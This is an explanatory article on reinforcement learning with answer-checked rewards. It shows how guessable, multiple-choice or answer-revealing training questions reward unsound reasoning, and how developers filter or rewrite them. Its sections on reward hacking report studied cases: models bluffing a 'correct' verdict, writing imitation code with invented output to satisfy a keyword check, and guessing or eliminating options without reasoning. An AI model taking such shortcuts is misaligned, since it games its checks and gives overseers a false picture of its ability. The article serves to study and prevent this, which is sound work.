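# Guessable and answer-revealing questions in the reinforcement learning of reasoning models

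## How answer-checked training works, and which questions can be answered without reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working (the chain of thought) before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model attempts a question many times, an automatic check marks each final answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely to recur. The first models trained successfully this way were OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the whole industry turning to the method soon afterwards.

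RLVR needs only questions and their correct answers, not worked solutions, which makes training data far easier to obtain. But a model can answer some questions correctly without working them out, and some questions reveal the answer in their own text. The model then earns its reward even if its reasoning is unsound. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, and experiments have produced mixed results.

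### One training step

Suppose a training set pairs the question "How many primes are below 50?" with the reference answer 15. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) The model receives only the question and writes a batch of responses. The responses differ because the software picks each next word partly at random. One lists the primes in order, another strikes out the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7, and another counts 39 as a prime and gets 16.

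Each response ends with a final answer in a fixed place, usually inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. A short search pattern can extract the answer "regardless of how the model arrived at it", as Lambert puts it. A verifier then compares it with the reference answer and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The comparison can be elaborate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection, describes a symbolic-algebra program that checks mathematical answers, since one quantity can be written in several ways. It also describes a second language model that judges answers in science.

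The update comes last. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm and the one behind R1, scores each response against the others written for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$ for all $G$ responses, and $A_i$ is the response's "advantage". If 4 of 16 responses reach 15, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) warns that training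 a model too weak to get any attempt right can waste money indefinitely.

Developers repeat the step thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, the version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question.

The advantage attaches to a response as a whole. This kind of GRPO has no separate score for the working, so when a response ends in the right answer, the text that led up to that answer becomes more probable too, good or bad. (R1-Zero did earn a second reward for putting its working between the proper tags. That reward had nothing to do with whether the working was correct.)

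### Reward hacking, and what the final answer leaves out

What can go wrong here is usually called reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as models converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it more formally, in terms of a true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and a proxy reward, which a program can compute. Reward hacking occurs when training systematically moves the model towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. The definition does not require intent, although the word "hacking" suggests it.

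In RLVR the true objective is, roughly, that the model should solve problems by sound reasoning. The proxy is a matching answer. Verma points out that such a verifier, unlike a human judge or a model imitating one, cannot be flattered, and that it can still be checking the wrong thing. Write $c$ for the chain of thought, $a$ for the final answer and $a^*$ for the reference answer, and the reward is

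$$r(c, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The chain of thought appears only on the left-hand side, so two responses with the same final answer get the same reward, even if one is a derivation and the other is a guess preceded by plausible sentences.

A response can also earn the reward without guessing, if its reasoning errors cancel out. Suppose a response wrongly lists 1 as a prime and omits 2. The list still has 15 entries, the correct number, so the reward is 1. A response with a correct answer but unsound reasoning is called a false positive, and some papers call its reward spurious. Measuring how common false positives are requires grading the reasoning separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines two indicators for each response, one for whether the chain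 of thought is logically accurate and complete and one for whether the answer is correct. The reward uses only the answer indicator.

A false positive concerns a single response, while reward hacking is a drift of the whole model, so a few false positives need not cause it. Sound reasoning also produces correct answers, and if it does so much more often than anything else the model tries, rewarding correct answers will mostly reward sound reasoning. That is presumably why RLVR works. Whether training rewards reasoning therefore depends largely on how often unsound responses reach the right answer, which varies with the question and its wording.

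### One problem in four formats

"How many primes are below 50?" is fairly hard to guess when no options are shown. A model guessing blindly has dozens of whole numbers to choose from, and a near miss earns no reward. The textbook approximation for the number of primes below $n$ is $n/\ln n$, which gives 12.8 for 50. A model that used it and rounded would answer 13 and get no reward. The easiest way to score without counting is to remember the answer, which is plausible because lists of small primes and their totals are common on the web.

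If the question offers four options, 10, 15, 20 and 25, a blind guess succeeds one time in four. The approximation of 12.8, which earned nothing without options, now earns full marks because 15 is the closest option. Carelessly chosen options make the question even easier. If they are 15, 28, 35 and 50, the model can reach the answer without identifying any prime other than 2. Because 2 is the only even prime, at most 25 of the numbers below 50 can be prime, which rules out the other three options.

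The yes/no version is "Is the number of primes below 50 odd?" The answer is yes, and a random guess is right half the time. A model that miscounts the primes as 13 or 17 will also answer yes and get the same reward as one that correctly counts 15. In the open-ended version, the verifier would mark both miscounts wrong.

"Show that there are 15 primes below 50" is the easiest of these questions to pass when a verifier compares only final answers, even though it looks the most demanding because it asks for an argument. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to copy it. A model can also use the answer less blatantly, by counting 14 primes and then adjusting its list until it has 15 entries. Catching that requires a grader that reads the list, which takes more work than comparing final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* leaves proofs out of its mathematics data because their correctness is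 hard to determine.

### Four routes to an unearned reward

The example contains four ways to reach the rewarded answer without the reasoning the question's author intended, and they call for different remedies.

Random guessing requires no knowledge of the subject. Its success rate depends on how many answers are available and how evenly the correct ones are spread among them. Increasing the number of options from four to ten lowers the success rate from 25% to 10%.

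Eliminating weak options takes some knowledge, though less than the question was meant to require. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, distinguish it from guessing because it depends on the quality of the distractors (the wrong options) as well as their number. Adding six more absurd options to the primes question would not make it harder for a model that can see they are absurd. Whether elimination counts as a shortcut is partly a matter of taste. The argument that at most 25 numbers below 50 can be prime is valid, and a teacher might be pleased to see it. But it isn't the counting the question was meant to practise, and it doesn't lead to an answer without the options.

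A model can copy the correct answer whenever there is answer leakage, meaning that the answer, or text that reveals it, is somewhere the model can read. "Show that" questions are the obvious case. Less obvious sources are a later part of an exercise that assumes the result of an earlier part, a hint, or a file the model can open while it works. The number of options doesn't affect whether the model can copy the answer.

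Whether a model can recall an answer depends on what it read before reinforcement learning began. Language models are first pretrained on an enormous body of text, which may contain the training question together with its answer. This is called contamination. Recall is the most awkward of the four because the obvious repairs don't prevent it. Even if a developer deletes the options and removes every hint from the wording, a model that remembers the answer 15 will still write 15. The line between a shortcut and a legitimate answer is blurry here too. For many medical questions, such as which nerve supplies a given muscle, a competent person would answer from memory, and there may be little to derive.

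A model may combine these routes. It may rule out two options for good reasons and guess between the remaining two, or partly remember a number and use the options to identify it.

Open-ended questions can be guessable too, even when they are hard to solve. One example asks for how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 2 the equation $x^n + y^n = z^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The answer is 0, which is Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it, but somebody who had never heard of the theorem might well try 0 first. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists several kinds of guessable open-ended question: those whose answer is one of a few common values, such as 0, 1 or π; those that ask for something with only a few possible values; and those whose wording gives a short list of candidates. For instance, the rank of a three-by-three matrix has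 to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so asking for it is in effect a four-option multiple-choice question. If nearly all the answers in a training set were 0 or 1, a model could do well on it just by learning to guess those values.

### Why developers use closed formats anyway

Developers still train on closed formats (multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions), partly because so many of these questions exist. Schools, universities and licensing bodies have been writing them for decades, and dataset builders have already collected many of them. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 22,000 multiple-choice science questions among its training data. Each has four to eight options, and nearly half of the questions are in chemistry. For medicine, *G3PO* (2026) used an existing collection of 23,500 multiple-choice questions, which its compilers had drawn from the training sets of other datasets.

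Multiple-choice questions are also easy to grade. *StructVRM* (2025) uses exact matching for them and calls the method low-cost and deterministic. Open-ended answers are much harder to grade. If the reference answer is 3.5 m/s, the verifier has to decide whether to accept 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. Reflection found that its judge models were inconsistent about this, and its developers rewrote questions to specify units and precision. Their mathematics checker also had too little support at first for answers typed in plain characters, such as sqrt(13), instead of typesetting code. A correct answer marked wrong is a false negative, and it misleads training in the opposite direction from a lucky guess. False negatives are rare with multiple-choice questions because the verifier only compares two letters.

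The third attraction of multiple-choice questions is that they extend answer-checked training beyond mathematics and programming. Answers in those two fields can be checked by matching a number or running tests, but most professional fields have no such check. A good open-ended answer to a clinical or legal question may be a paragraph, with many acceptable wordings, and grading it takes an expert or a language model standing in for one. A one-line program can mark a multiple-choice question on the same subject. *Unilaw-R1* (2025), which describes a legal reasoning model, evaluates it on legal multiple-choice questions, some with one correct option and some with several.

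Developers have weighed these advantages differently from the start. DeepSeek trained R1 on its 22,000 multiple-choice questions, but *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on another reasoning model published the same month, excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions.

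## What a lucky answer does to the learning signal

Whether closed formats are worth using depends partly on how many rewards go to unsound reasoning. We can't tell that number from the rewards alone, but we can use elementary probability to work out what determines it.

### The share of rewards that are false positives

Guo and colleagues split the probability of a reward according to whether the reasoning is sound:

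$$\Pr[r=1] = \Pr[\text{sound}]\,\Pr[a=a^*\mid \text{sound}] + \Pr[\text{unsound}]\,\Pr[a=a^*\mid \text{unsound}]$$

The second product is the probability of a false positive. For a question with $n$ options, they model its last factor as a mixture:

$$\Pr[a=a^*\mid \text{unsound}] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of random guessing. At $\lambda = 1$, every unsound response ends in a random guess, which is correct with probability $1/n$. The term $s$ is the probability that bad reasoning leads to the right option when the model isn't guessing at random. Weak distractors raise $s$ because only the right option looks plausible. Strong distractors lower it, possibly below $1/n$, because common mistakes lead to them.

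Suppose a model reasons soundly 10% of the time, always gets the right answer when it does, and otherwise guesses at random. Out of 1,000 responses to a four-option question, 100 are sound and 900 are guesses, of which 225 are correct. The verifier rewards 325 responses, and 225 of them (69%) are false positives. The table repeats the calculation for other formats and for models that reason soundly more often.

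| Chance that an unsound response hits the answer | False positives among rewards, 10% sound | 50% sound | 90% sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (yes/no) | 82% | 33% | 5% |
| 25% (four options) | 69% | 20% | 3% |
| 10% (ten options) | 47% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

A question's format matters a great deal when the model can rarely solve it, but hardly matters when the model nearly always can. This is a problem because developers want to train mostly on questions the model can't yet solve reliably.

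The table assumes blind guessing, so it leaves out $s$. If half the weight is on guessing ($\lambda = 0.5$) and weak distractors give $s = 0.7$, unsound reasoning succeeds on the four-option question 47.5% of the time, which makes it nearly as bad as a yes/no question. Going from four options to ten would lower that only to 40%, because extra options affect only the guessing term. If strong distractors lower $s$ to 0.1, the hit rate is only 30% even with two options. Guo and colleagues tested better distractors for this reason, as a later section describes.

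*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to estimate how many of a small untrained model's correct answers are guesses. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the estimated share is about 53% on AQuA, which has five options per question, and 30% and 23% on two four-option mathematics tests. These estimates assume that the model picks uniformly at random whenever it fails to solve a question.

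Wang and colleagues also looked for guessable answers in MATH, a standard training set of open-ended competition problems. About 24% of its answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10, and a random pick from that range would be right 4.8% of the time on those problems. With the 10% rate of sound reasoning used above, 30% of the rewards would still be false positives. They class 56% of MATH as "bounded" in this way, but their threshold is low enough to include problems where a guess succeeds one time in 200. They also report that picking at random among the ten most common answers scores 20.6%. A random pick can't do better than always choosing the most common answer, 2, which is correct for only 2.69% of problems. The 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is among the ten most common.

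### What happens inside a group of guesses

If nobody can solve a question and each of $G$ guesses succeeds with probability $g$, the chance of a mix of right and wrong answers, without which GRPO learns nothing, is

$$1 - g^G - (1-g)^G$$

With eight guesses, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is about 99% for a yes/no question, 90% for four options and 57% for ten. For an open-ended question with a thousand equally likely answers, it is 0.8%. So an impossible open-ended question almost always produces no update, which is the right outcome, while an impossible four-option question usually produces an update that is just noise. Sampling more responses makes this worse. With the 16 per question that DeepSeek used, the four-option figure rises to 99%.

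When some guesses are correct, training makes the text before them more probable, even though it didn't cause the success. Over many questions these effects should largely cancel, because a lucky guess is no more likely after one way of writing than another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this kind of sampling noise to genetic drift in a population, and show that its typical size shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. The effect on the answer itself doesn't cancel. The correct letter becomes more probable every time the question comes up, so a model that sees the question repeatedly can memorise the letter, and a model trained on an answer key with too many Cs can learn to prefer C.

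GRPO also gives rare successes extra weight. When $n^+$ responses are right and $n^-$ are wrong, each right one has an advantage of

$$A^+ = \sqrt{n^-/n^+}$$

A lone correct answer among 16 therefore gets a weight of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer in a group that is half right. This is a good rule for hard open-ended problems, where a lone correct answer is probably a rare piece of good reasoning. On a four-option question, blind guessing would get four of 16 right on average, so a single correct answer is worse than chance but still gets the largest weight.

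Wang and colleagues propose a replacement, SignBalance, which gives every correct response the same weight. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model on MATH with each method. SignBalance scored higher than GRPO on AQuA (35.4% against 29.5%) and SAT mathematics (71.9% against 65.6%), but lower on the open-ended MATH-500 (53.6% against 56.6%). These results are weak evidence about guessing, because all the SAT scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a gap of four questions, and the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint using the average score on the same tests.

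A false positive also changes the advantages of the other responses in its group, as *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) points out. Suppose two of eight responses are right, one by sound reasoning and one by luck. A grader that could read the reasoning would give the sound response an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38. The answer-only verifier gives both right responses +1.73 and the remaining six −0.58. The lucky response gains most, the sound one loses a third of its advantage, and the six failures get a larger penalty than they should.

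### Why a guessed question looks well chosen

Since uniform groups produce no update, a developer has good reason to prefer questions with an intermediate pass rate. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO with a perfect verifier, the speed of learning on a question with pass rate $q$ is proportional to $[q(1-q)]^{3/2}$. Learning is fastest at a pass rate of 50%. Its speed is 65% of the maximum at a pass rate of 25%, and less than 1% of the maximum at a pass rate of 1%.

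Guessing alone produces a pass rate of 50% on a yes/no question and 25% on a four-option one. A yes/no question that the model can't solve therefore has exactly the pass rate that is supposed to be ideal, and a four-option question it can't solve isn't far off. An open-ended question it can't solve has a pass rate of zero, so any filter on pass rate would drop it.

If unsound responses succeed with probability $g$, a pass rate of $q$ implies that the model reasons soundly at a rate of $(q-g)/(1-g)$. A pass rate of 50% on a four-option question then means sound reasoning about a third of the time, and 25% means none. To find four-option questions that the model solves by sound reasoning half the time, one should look for a pass rate of 62.5%. This correction requires a value for $g$, which weak distractors can push well above $1/n$, and more than a handful of samples. With only eight samples,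 a model guessing blindly on a four-option question gets four or more right about 11% of the time.

### Luck alone weakens the preference for sound reasoning

Sound responses can earn more reward on average than unsound ones even when most rewards are false positives. The direction of learning depends on this difference in averages, so none of this proves that guessing ruins training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* states this as a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that sound reasoning gives the right answer, $\beta$ the probability that unsound reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of responses that are sound. For large groups the average advantages are

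$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{unsound}] = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the average sound response gains and the average unsound response loses. The next table applies the formulas to the running example, with 10% of responses sound and $\alpha = 1$. Its last column gives the share of the variation in advantages that soundness accounts for. The rest is luck.

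| $\beta$ | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, unsound | Variation due to soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.00 | −0.33 | 100% |
| 1% | +2.86 | −0.32 | 91% |
| 10% | +2.06 | −0.23 | 47% |
| 25% | +1.44 | −0.16 | 23% |
| 50% | +0.90 | −0.10 | 9% |

Training on the yes/no question still favours sound reasoning, even though 82% of the rewards go to guesses. Guesses receive more rewards only because they outnumber soundly reasoned answers nine to one. Half of them fail, and the failures outweigh the successes. However, the signal is much weaker, and most of the change in the weights is noise.

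Rad and colleagues study verifiers that make mistakes and arrive at the same quantity. They define $J$ as the rate at which the verifier accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones, which equals $\alpha - \beta$ if "good" means soundly reasoned. In their model, the share of bad responses shrinks towards zero when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero and grows towards one when $J$ is negative. Errors that leave $J$ positive therefore change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which they summarise as "rate, not fate". At $J = 0.5$, the yes/no case, they estimate that training needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. The formulas above give roughly the same slowdown when half the responses are sound, but about a threefold slowdown when training starts with 10% sound.

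Experiments with artificial errors broadly agree. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and found that accuracy switched from rising to falling as $J$ crossed zero. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained two models on sums of long decimals and rewarded half of all wrong answers at random, the same chance of reward that a guess has on a yes/no question. This lowered final accuracy from 85.6% to 82.2% in one model and from 93.5% to 87.4% in the other. In code generation, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) measured losses within 1 percentage point at noise rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

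In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reject the general claim that RLVR is robust to noise. They object, in part, that the experiments behind the claim flip rewards at random, while real verifiers are mostly fixed rules that make the same mistake every time. This objection is only partly right for multiple-choice questions. The verifier is a fixed rule, but a blind guess is right or wrong at random, so random-noise theory describes guessing fairly well. The theory doesn't describe a model that has found a cue in the options and uses it consistently.

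### When the shortcut pays better

The theorem's condition, $\alpha > \beta$, looks very safe for complete and accurate derivations, which nearly always end in the right answer. But early in a response, a sound derivation looks much like one that goes wrong halfway. At that stage the shortcut competes with any attempt to work the problem out, and such attempts can fail often.

Suppose that working through a hard four-option question succeeds 30% of the time, while picking the option that looks most like a textbook answer succeeds 45% of the time. If the model does each half the time, the mean reward is 0.375. Measured in standard deviations of the reward, the average advantage is about −0.15 for an honest attempt and +0.15 for the shortcut. Training therefore makes honest attempts rarer, including the sound ones. Strong distractors help only partly. They make the shortcut less successful,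 but they also match honest mistakes that would otherwise have matched no option and led to a second try.

Honest attempts can improve with practice, however, so training may still come to favour them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, in a setting where the shortcut always earns a reward. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct" earns a fixed reward $b$ without any check. The verdict "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. When the function is buggy, "correct" is a bluff with a guaranteed reward, while an honest attempt earns $r$ with some probability $p$. If $b$ exceeds $pr$, every group that contains both bluffs and honest attempts favours the bluff on average.

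The researchers trained models on both sides of that threshold in seven conditions, including logic puzzles, two code models and school mathematics with an "I don't know" option. No run collapsed when honest attempts earned more reward than the bluff, with collapse defined as honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant items. Below the threshold, some runs recovered. On one set of logic puzzles, with honest attempts earning 95% as much as the bluff, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs and then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. At 93%, one of two runs recovered, and at 80% none did. When the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, keeping the average reward the same but giving nothing extra for improvement, all nine runs below the threshold collapsed. Recovery therefore depends on honest attempts improving before the model stops making them. In the 45%-against-30%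 example, the honest attempt earns only 67% as much as the shortcut, so recovery looks hopeless on these figures, although a shortcut that sometimes fails may behave differently from one that never does.

Bottman and Oblomkov also show that what a model learns on one question can spread to others. Half the programs in their code task were correct, and rewarding the model for labelling them correct made it label buggy programs correct too. In one setting just above the threshold, the model identified 26% of buggy programs after ten steps. With the correct programs removed from training, it identified 92%, though it later labelled every program buggy. A yes/no training set with too many yeses could do similar damage, and a calculation that treats each question separately would not capture it.

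Favouring short responses can also make guessing the better-rewarded strategy. If deriving the answer to a yes/no question succeeds 60% of the time and guessing succeeds 50% of the time, a length penalty of 0.15 on the longer response is enough to give guessing the higher average reward. A cap on length can have the same effect, because a derivation that is cut off before reaching an answer gets no reward. If a third of all derivations hit the cap, the overall success rate for derivations falls from 60% to 40%.

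The original GRPO formula also introduces a subtler bias by dividing each response's contribution to the loss by its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), as Wang and colleagues' account shows. With equal advantages, each token of a 50-token guess gets 20 times the weight of each token of a 1,000-token derivation. The division applies to penalties as well as rewards, so it doesn't by itself make a losing strategy win. It matters most when the shortcut and the derivation succeed equally often, as when the model already remembers the answer, because the shortcut is then reinforced faster.

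### What theories of noisy verifiers leave out

Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change during training, but they predict eventual success only while $J$ stays positive. A model can change $J$ by learning which unsound responses succeed. In Guo and colleagues' terms, as the model moves from blind guessing to using weak distractors, $\lambda$ falls, $s$ has more effect, and $\beta$ rises.

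Egashira and colleagues tested both random errors and systematic ones, where the verifier accepts any wrong answer with a certain property. When it accepted anything within 10% of the true sum, the two models' accuracy stalled at 69.2% and 54.3%, compared with 85.6% and 93.5% with a clean verifier. This resembles a multiple-choice question with widely spaced numbers, where a rough estimate is enough to find the right option. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6% and 2.0%. Accepting any response containing "Certainly" caused only a plateau, because a model can open with that word and still do the sum properly.

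These outcomes depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start, whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers, and how reliably it was rewarded. The initial error rate didn't predict them. When the "python" reward was granted only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and training was close to normal. This fits the idea of a race between the shortcut and honest learning, since clean training on these sums quickly raised honest accuracy from about 20%. It also suggests that an unreliable shortcut may lose even if it starts out ahead.

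Naturally occurring errors may do less harm than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested Rad and colleagues' prediction on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. False positives declined in one of its three families of runs, as the theory predicts, and their share stayed flat in the other two. The leaks clustered in particular tasks, which an average over the whole training set would hide.

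A developer who suspects that false positives are growing can't confirm it from the training rewards. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, assuming idealised training without sampling noise. Any record of prompts, responses and rewards is also consistent with every accepted response being correct. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of responses and a share $q$ of those are wrong, the share of correct responses is $p(1-q)$, which can fall while $p$ rises. For example, if acceptance goes from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted responses goes from 30% to 45%, correctness drops from 35% to 33% even though the reward rises.

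The same argument applies to reasoning if "correct" means "soundly reasoned", provided that sound reasoning always earns the reward. A rising pass rate on multiple-choice questions could reflect better reasoning or better guessing, and telling which requires grading the reasoning, as the studies of process accuracy in a later section do. A small amount of grading may be enough. In one of Moya and colleagues' experiments, a small model learned to satisfy a verifier that checked only the last two digits of its answer. The verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. A correction based on full checks of a random quarter of the accepted responses raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%.

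## What developers filter out, and their reasons

Because the rewards can't show which correct answers were lucky, many developers filter out guessable questions before training starts. *Kimi k1.5* reports that some difficult problems have simple answers that a model can easily guess. The developers dropped all multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, then tested each remaining question.

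### The eight-guess test

The team asks a model to guess the answer to each question without any chain of thought, and removes the question if any of eight guesses is right. The team chose eight because this removed most of the easily guessed questions, but it gives no figures.

Simple probability shows what such a test should catch. If each guess is independent and correct with probability $p$, the chance of removal is

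$$1-(1-p)^8$$

The table applies this to guesses spread evenly over all possible answers. The last column comes from the earlier example of a model that reasons soundly 10% of the time and otherwise guesses.

| Possible answers | Questions removed by eight guesses | False positives among rewards if the question stays in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 82% |
| 4 | 90% | 69% |
| 10 | 57% | 47% |
| 21 (whole numbers from −10 to 10) | 32% | 30% |
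| 100 | 8% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The first rows matter even though the team had already removed the closed formats, because an open-ended question about the rank of a three-by-three matrix also has only four possible answers. The test removes most questions like that and keeps nearly all of those with a thousand possible answers. It is less effective between these extremes. About 43% of ten-answer questions survive, and nearly half of the rewards they produce in this example would come from lucky guesses. Removing 90% of the ten-answer questions would take 22 guesses, which would still remove only 2% of the thousand-answer questions.

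These figures apply when the model can repeat a guess. If it could not, the test would catch every question with four possible answers in eight guesses, and 80% of those with ten.

Whether the test removes a question depends on how likely the model is to guess the correct answer. If that probability is 8.3%, the test removes the question half the time. The number of possible answers is only a rough guide to the probability, because models don't guess evenly among them. Fermat's equation could in principle have any number of solutions, but if a model answers 0 half the time, the test will remove the question 99.6% of the time. If a yes/no question gets past the format filter and has a surprising answer that the model gives only 3% of the time, it will survive the test 78% of the time, even though a model that learns during training to give the other answer will get it right.

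A model can also guess an answer from what answers of that kind usually look like. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) reports examples from CORE-Bench, which asks AI agents to reproduce the results of published research. Some agents reported a p-value (a measure of statistical significance) as "<0.05" without completing the task, because papers so often report that value. Other tasks asked for the colour or label of a line in a plot, which leaves few plausible answers. CORE-Bench is used for testing, not training, but similar training questions would have the same weakness.

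The eight-guess test will also remove some good questions, because it can't distinguish lucky guesses from answers the model remembers from pretraining or gets by doing short calculations without writing anything down. This is probably a small loss for a developer, since a model can learn little about reasoning from a question it can answer immediately.

A more serious limitation is that the test doesn't let the model write anything before answering, while in training it can write at length. For example, if a question asks which positive whole number $x$ satisfies $x^3 + x = 4{,}930$, eight blind guesses could easily miss 17, but a model with room to write can try one number after another until one fits. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) calls this guess-and-verify, and conjectures that answer-only rewards encourage it because it is always better than giving up. The method is acceptable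 for this equation, but on a question meant to exercise a derivation, it is a shortcut that the eight-guess test would miss.

The Kimi team also adjusts the reward for response length, which gives it another reason to worry about guesses, although its report doesn't make this connection. Among correct responses to a question, the shortest gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. Among wrong ones, the shortest loses nothing and the longest loses 0.5. The team multiplies these amounts by a weight and adds them to the ordinary reward. As with the length penalty described earlier, a short guess can earn more on average than a long derivation that succeeds more often. The team left the length term out of the first phase of training because it could slow early progress, then used it for the rest.

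### Filtering by format

*Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of finding and removing closed-format questions in a large collection. The team started with 643,374 existing mathematics problems and ended with a reinforcement learning dataset of 251,122. They excluded closed formats because training could reward lucky guesses.

They used two filters for each closed format and removed any question that either one flagged. One filter searched for text patterns, such as the letters A to D in order, after deleting phrases like "rectangle ABCD" that would cause false matches. The other used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to check whether the question was multiple-choice, true/false or yes/no.

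| Format | Flagged by pattern | Flagged by model | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 114,036 | 109,281 | 117,018 |
| True/false | 830 | 122 | 949 |
| Yes/no | 5,357 | 172 | 5,375 |

Albalak and colleagues refined the model-based filters over five to eight rounds, until they measured a recall (the share of unwanted questions that a filter catches) above 98%. That figure looks plausible for multiple-choice questions, since the two filters agree on 91% of the questions that either one flagged.

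It is hard to believe for yes/no questions. Outside one small collection of olympiad problems, the pattern flagged 5,166 questions as yes/no and the model flagged three, with no overlap. Either the model missed nearly all the yes/no questions, or the pattern discarded about 5,000 ordinary ones.

The way the team checked its filters helps explain how such a gap could go unnoticed. In each round, the researchers read 100 questions that the model had flagged and 100 that it hadn't. Yes/no questions make up only about 1% of the 463,426 problems that reached this stage. Even if a filter missed half of them, a random sample of 100 unflagged questions would contain none of the ones it missed more than half the time. Because either filter could remove a question, the training set is probably cleaner than the model-based filter alone would have left it, though some good questions were removed too.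 The researchers say they made the filters stricter than necessary.

The multiple-choice filter alone removed 18% of the original collection. About 83% of the removed questions came from Chinese school examinations, so the filter changed the dataset's level and subject mix as well as its format. It also removed 73% of a much smaller set of American competition problems, a loss the researchers regretted.

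*Big-Math* has no filter for open-ended questions with guessable answers. A problem whose answer is 0 or 1 passes if it has a single part, requires no proof and lists no answer options.

### Rewriting multiple-choice questions

To recover some of the questions they had removed, Albalak and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, rewrite multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. The model first extracts the mathematical content and plans how to remove the options, then writes the new question. It then judges whether the new question stands alone, keeps all the original information and is open-ended. A last step checks that the record of these steps is complete.

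One question that survived the filtering asks for the sum of the prime factors of 2010 and gives 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210 as options. The new version asks for the sum as a single integer, so the model has to find 2, 3, 5 and 67 and add them without seeing 77 as a candidate.

Removing the lettered options from a multiple-choice question is not always enough. One original question asks whether the product of two numbers is greater than, equal to or less than the product of two others computed from them. The rewritten version lists no options but requires the answer to be >, < or =, so the judging step rejected it as still effectively multiple-choice.

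The procedure produced 88,983 questions that passed the judging and checking steps. The researchers then had a small Llama model attempt each question eight times and the large Llama model attempt it three times. They kept a question if at least one of the 11 attempts matched the reference answer and the small model got at least one of its eight wrong. That left 48,698 questions, which the usual filters reduced to 47,010, about 40% of the multiple-choice questions they started with.

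Requiring one success is a sensible way to remove questions with wrong reference answers, but it also favours guessable questions. If neither model can solve a question but each attempt has a 10% chance of guessing the answer, the question passes 69% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it passes 1% of the time. Kimi's test instead removes guessable questions, since it discards a question as soon as one guess succeeds. A developer could combine the two by keeping only questions that a model sometimes answers correctly with reasoning and never without it.

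ByteDance, the Chinese company behind *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), also rewrites multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer ones. It says it does this to eliminate guessing and assess reasoning better. The questions belong to a training set of 100,000 problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which ByteDance selected from several hundred thousand.

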